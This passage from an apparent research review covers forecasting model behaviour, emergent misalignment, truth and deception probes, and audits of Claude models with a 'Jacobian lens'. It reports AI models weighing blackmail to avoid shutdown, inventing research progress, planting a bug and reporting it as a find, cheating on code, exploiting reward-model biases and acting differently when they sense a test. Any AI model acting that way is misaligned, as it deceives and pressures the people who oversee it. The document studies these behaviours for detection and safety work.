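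The score did better than several alternatives. In Qwen, the similarity between the model's activity in the training and target domains had a correlation of only 0.11 with the change in accuracy. A comparison of activity before and after fine-tuning reached 0.61, although it had the advantage of using the fine-tuned model. None of these alternatives used the text alone. Qwen lost the most accuracy in engineering, chemistry and physics, which all require calculation, so counting the numbers in the questions might have ranked the subjects nearly as well.

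The test was also not completely blind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues selected the subjects in which accuracy changed most or least, then calculated the correlations on those subjects. Extreme cases usually give a higher correlation than the full range, and someone making a real forecast would not yet know which subjects were extreme.

### Size but not direction

The score cannot be negative, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of the change in accuracy. It therefore predicts how much fine-tuning will affect a subject, but not whether the model will get better or worse at it. They explain that accuracy fell in almost every subject anyway. Llama got worse in all 14 subjects, by between 0.1% in business and 12% in engineering, while Gemma improved only in mathematics.

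In these experiments, predicting a loss in every domain would have been right nearly every time. But when Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on four kinds of reasoning, performance improved in every domain, and the score can't be used to distinguish these situations. Even the subject of the training data doesn't reliably predict whether accuracy will rise or fall. After fine-tuning on LIMO, Qwen's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 81.3% on a separate mathematics test but fell by 2.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro.

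Forecasting the size of a change can still help developers decide where to protect a model. In another experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law examples to LIMO, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores. The model then performed about equally well in both subjects and kept most of its gain in mathematics. But the researchers had chosen engineering and law because they already knew that these subjects had changed most and least.

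The forecasts failed under reinforcement learning. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen on mathematics, the score correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy. The worked examples no longer identified the right features, perhaps because reinforcement learning rewards the model's own solutions instead of having it copy the given ones. The correlation was strong again when they used the features that had changed most. Finding those features requires the trained model, so the score can then be used to reduce testing, but not to decide whether to train the model.

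### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a case of transfer that experts had not expected. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not tell the user about the flaws. The data contained only code, but when asked open questions on unrelated topics, the model sometimes recommended dangerous acts or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

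Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the assistant gave the same insecure code to users who had requested it for a computer security class. The model therefore seems to have generalised from the apparent bad intent rather than from the code itself.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The team also produced cleaner examples of it by training on other narrowly harmful data. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier models, and the effect appeared in three model families, including models with only half a billion parameters. Adding a rank-1 matrix, which writes along a single direction, to the weights in one place was enough to cause the effect.

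In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on insecure code or risky financial advice. They then had each model answer 320 questions about harmful topics or 1,414 ordinary user questions, many times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for harmlessness or for alignment with human values.

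For each question, they took the activity a that the question produced before fine-tuning and measured its squared projection on 150 random directions:

vⱼ = (a · dⱼ)²

A regression then predicted the later score from these 150 numbers. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting, and shuffling the scores removed the relationship. Activity in the pretrained model, before any instruction training, also predicted the later score.

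The regression predicts behaviour on new questions, but not the effects of a new kind of training. It requires scores from a model that has already become misaligned, so Betley and colleagues could not have used it to predict the misalignment they found. It also lacks a baseline that uses only the text. A question about medicines probably gives a model more opportunity to cause harm than one about film titles, and a classifier might detect this from the words alone.

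Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues come closer to an explanation in another experiment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of the model's activity on each test question lay along the main directions of its activity on the training questions. In a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shift in activity after fine-tuning resembled the shift on the training questions, while overlap with random directions explained 3%. In the last layer, overlap with the training questions explained only 26%. The experiment measured the model's activity while it read the question, so the result doesn't establish how harmful the answer will be.

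Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several schedules for the size of the weight updates on the financial data, but found none that let a model learn the bad advice equally well and remain much better aligned elsewhere. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment is more efficient and stable for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one subject. That may be why the narrow data had such wide effects.

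### Probes for truth

Most studies of probes report the AUROC. For a truth probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

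They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. In that test, true statements counted as lies because they went against the user's expectation, so a probe that tracks truth should do badly. The failure on sycophantic answers is clearer, because the model had answered the same science and mathematics questions differently when it wasn't given the user's opinion.

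When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it worked in every one. The model therefore has directions that separate true from false, or honest from dishonest, across these domains, but training a probe on a single domain doesn't identify them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found something similar. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets and testing on a fourth raised the AUROC by 23 to 42 percentage points.

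The choice of layer also affects transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they scored false statements higher than true ones. Probes from the middle layers handled the negated statements well, a difference that accuracy in the training domain would not have revealed.

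Ying and colleagues found a measure that predicts transfer between probes almost perfectly. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, trained in domains A and B, it is

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the activity in domain B. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the probes. The close fit is less surprising than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on data from B. The probe for B is nearly perfect there, so the other one will do well if its scores agree. Researchers also need labelled examples from B to train the second probe, and they could use those examples to test the first probe directly.

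Further training can make an earlier result out of date. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the chat version.

### Probes for deception and hallucination

Deception probes have similar problems. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data in models of four sizes, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles the probes had not seen, but the probes still failed to transfer between domains.

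Several specialised probes may therefore work better than one general probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They chose the matching probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper limit. An organisation would have to know in advance which kind of deception to expect.

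Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested detectors for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers that a model gives with confidence. Their detector doesn't look for a truth direction. It uses how much the activity and attention change from layer to layer, along with the probabilities of the chosen words. They trained it in English or Arabic on the same 772 questions from TruthfulQA, with separate questions for training and testing. The table gives the AUROC:

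| Model | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Silma | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Ministral | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Aya | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

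The detector transferred almost without loss in Phi-4-mini, but in Silma it did worse than guessing. In Aya, transfer worked from English to Arabic but largely failed from Arabic to English. Nobody could have inferred these differences from the detectors' accuracy in the original language.

Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models transfer better than models optimised for Arabic because their activity overlaps more between the languages. Six models are too few to establish this. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled the features separately for each language, using the whole set of test questions. This gave the detector some help that it would not have if it saw one Arabic answer at a time.

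Detectors do not always transfer worse to a new dataset than to a new language. Alansari and colleagues tested two detectors for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. The detector trained on HalluScore itself had an AUROC of 0.57, while the one trained on the Arabic TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.72. The researchers attribute the difference to clearer examples in TruthfulQA. A low score after transfer can therefore reflect poor training data or a lack of shared representations.

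### Steering in a new domain

A direction that works as a probe in many domains may still be a poor way to change behaviour. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but steering along the direction common to all domains made its answers slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce true answers.

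If so, we need to predict separately how well probes and steering will work in a new domain. The general direction is the better choice for detecting falsehoods in an untested domain, but the evidence gives no reason to expect that steering with it would make the model more truthful there.

Directions for other properties have carried over better. Li and colleagues selected components on mathematics problems, and amplifying those components improved the programs a model wrote. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment with a direction derived from pairs of prompts that presented the same content as a test or as an ordinary conversation. Steering along it moved a measure of the model's test awareness in the expected direction on all six sets of evaluations. That measure was read from internal activity, so the result doesn't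 show how the model's behaviour changed.

The evidence on steering is much thinner than that on probes. A fair test would fix the direction, layer and strength in one domain and apply them unchanged in another. Researchers who choose the best strength in each new domain are measuring what the direction can do after adjustment, not how well it transfers.

### Safety audits with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens lists the words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce. It may help auditors notice plans or suspicions that do not appear in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues used it on several safety tests of Claude.

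In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "black" (the start of "blackmail") as it read about the affair, and "survival" and "threat" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the scenario as artificial.

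Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected its behaviour. They removed the lens vectors for a list of words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation" and ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

| | Intact model | After removing the test-related vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

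The model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong. But the intact model had never blackmailed anyone partly because it recognised the test, so a developer who relied on that record to predict its behaviour in a real company might have been too optimistic. Ablation can also impair a model in other ways, so comparing these runs with ones in which the same number of unrelated words were removed would make the result more reliable.

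In other cases, the lens gave information missing from the model's answer. Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. It left them out of its answer and made up some research progress instead. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model took the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the point of that decision and then "fake".

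These are selected cases, and an auditor can find a meaning in many lists of words after the fact. Models with known hidden tendencies provide a better test. One such model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared at the start of its answers, but almost never in a comparison model. The words already appeared after training on invented documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on code.

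Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model, and the older logit lens did not show them either.

This comes close to a useful forecast, because readings on harmless questions point to behaviour that would appear elsewhere. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for, whereas an ordinary auditor would not know that "bias" was the important word among the top 25. In the cheating model, the signal and the misbehaviour were also both limited to code, so an auditor who asked only general questions would have missed the signal.

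### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model. The model performs some practised tasks without using the J-space, and a harmful habit might become automatic in the same way. The lens could also miss a plan that has no single-word name.

An automated auditor judged 18 claims about six transcripts, using either the lens or a method that trains a network to describe a model's activity in sentences. The two methods performed about equally well on four transcripts. In a fifth, the model had replied in Russian to an English message about drinking alone. The sentence method indicated that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start of the message, but the lens showed no sign of this before the word "vodka". The answers counted as correct came from the sentence method, so the comparison favoured that method and cannot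 settle which reading was right.

Rare events cause a further difficulty because false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to score awareness of being tested, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The sentence method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in a set of audit transcripts, and the score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUROC of 0.853. An AUROC of this size roughly allows a threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions along with 25% of the rest. Such a threshold would find 158 of the 198 positions but raise more than 23,000 false alarms. The score could help auditors decide which transcripts to read first, but a single high score would be weak evidence of awareness.

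### How far current forecasts reach

The difference in subject between two domains is a poor measure of how hard it will be to predict behaviour in one from evidence in the other. Truth probes have carried over from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, which share hardly any words, but they failed on science questions when a user's opinion could sway the model's answer. The difficulty seems to depend more on how the model is using a fact than on the fact's subject.

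Researchers can now make reasonably good forecasts for new questions of a familiar kind and, with probes from suitable layers, for other kinds of plain factual statement. They can also estimate which subjects supervised fine-tuning will affect most. Forecasts across languages are more reliable for some models than for others, so researchers have to check them against at least some labelled examples. No method described here would have predicted emergent misalignment from the training data and the original model alone.

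A forecast needs only a stable relationship between what researchers measure and what the model does later, and none of the successful forecasts required a full explanation of the mechanism. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles without knowing how the moon moves through space. Similarly, the transferability score can rank subjects even though nobody has traced how the 100 features affect an answer about engineering.

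Researchers who make such a forecast may not know when the relationship will stop holding. The transferability score worked for supervised fine-tuning but failed under reinforcement learning, and researchers learned this only by running a new experiment. With an account of the mechanism, they could have predicted which features each kind of training would change.

Even a partial explanation can lead researchers to predictions that a correlation would not. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of what it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

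On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty of the model's reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens vectors for ethical words that had become more active raised it to 0.22. On 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and the same kind of removal raised it only to 0.23. The forecast was correct in both tests, but part of the improvement in the role-play scenarios must have come from something other than the removed vectors.
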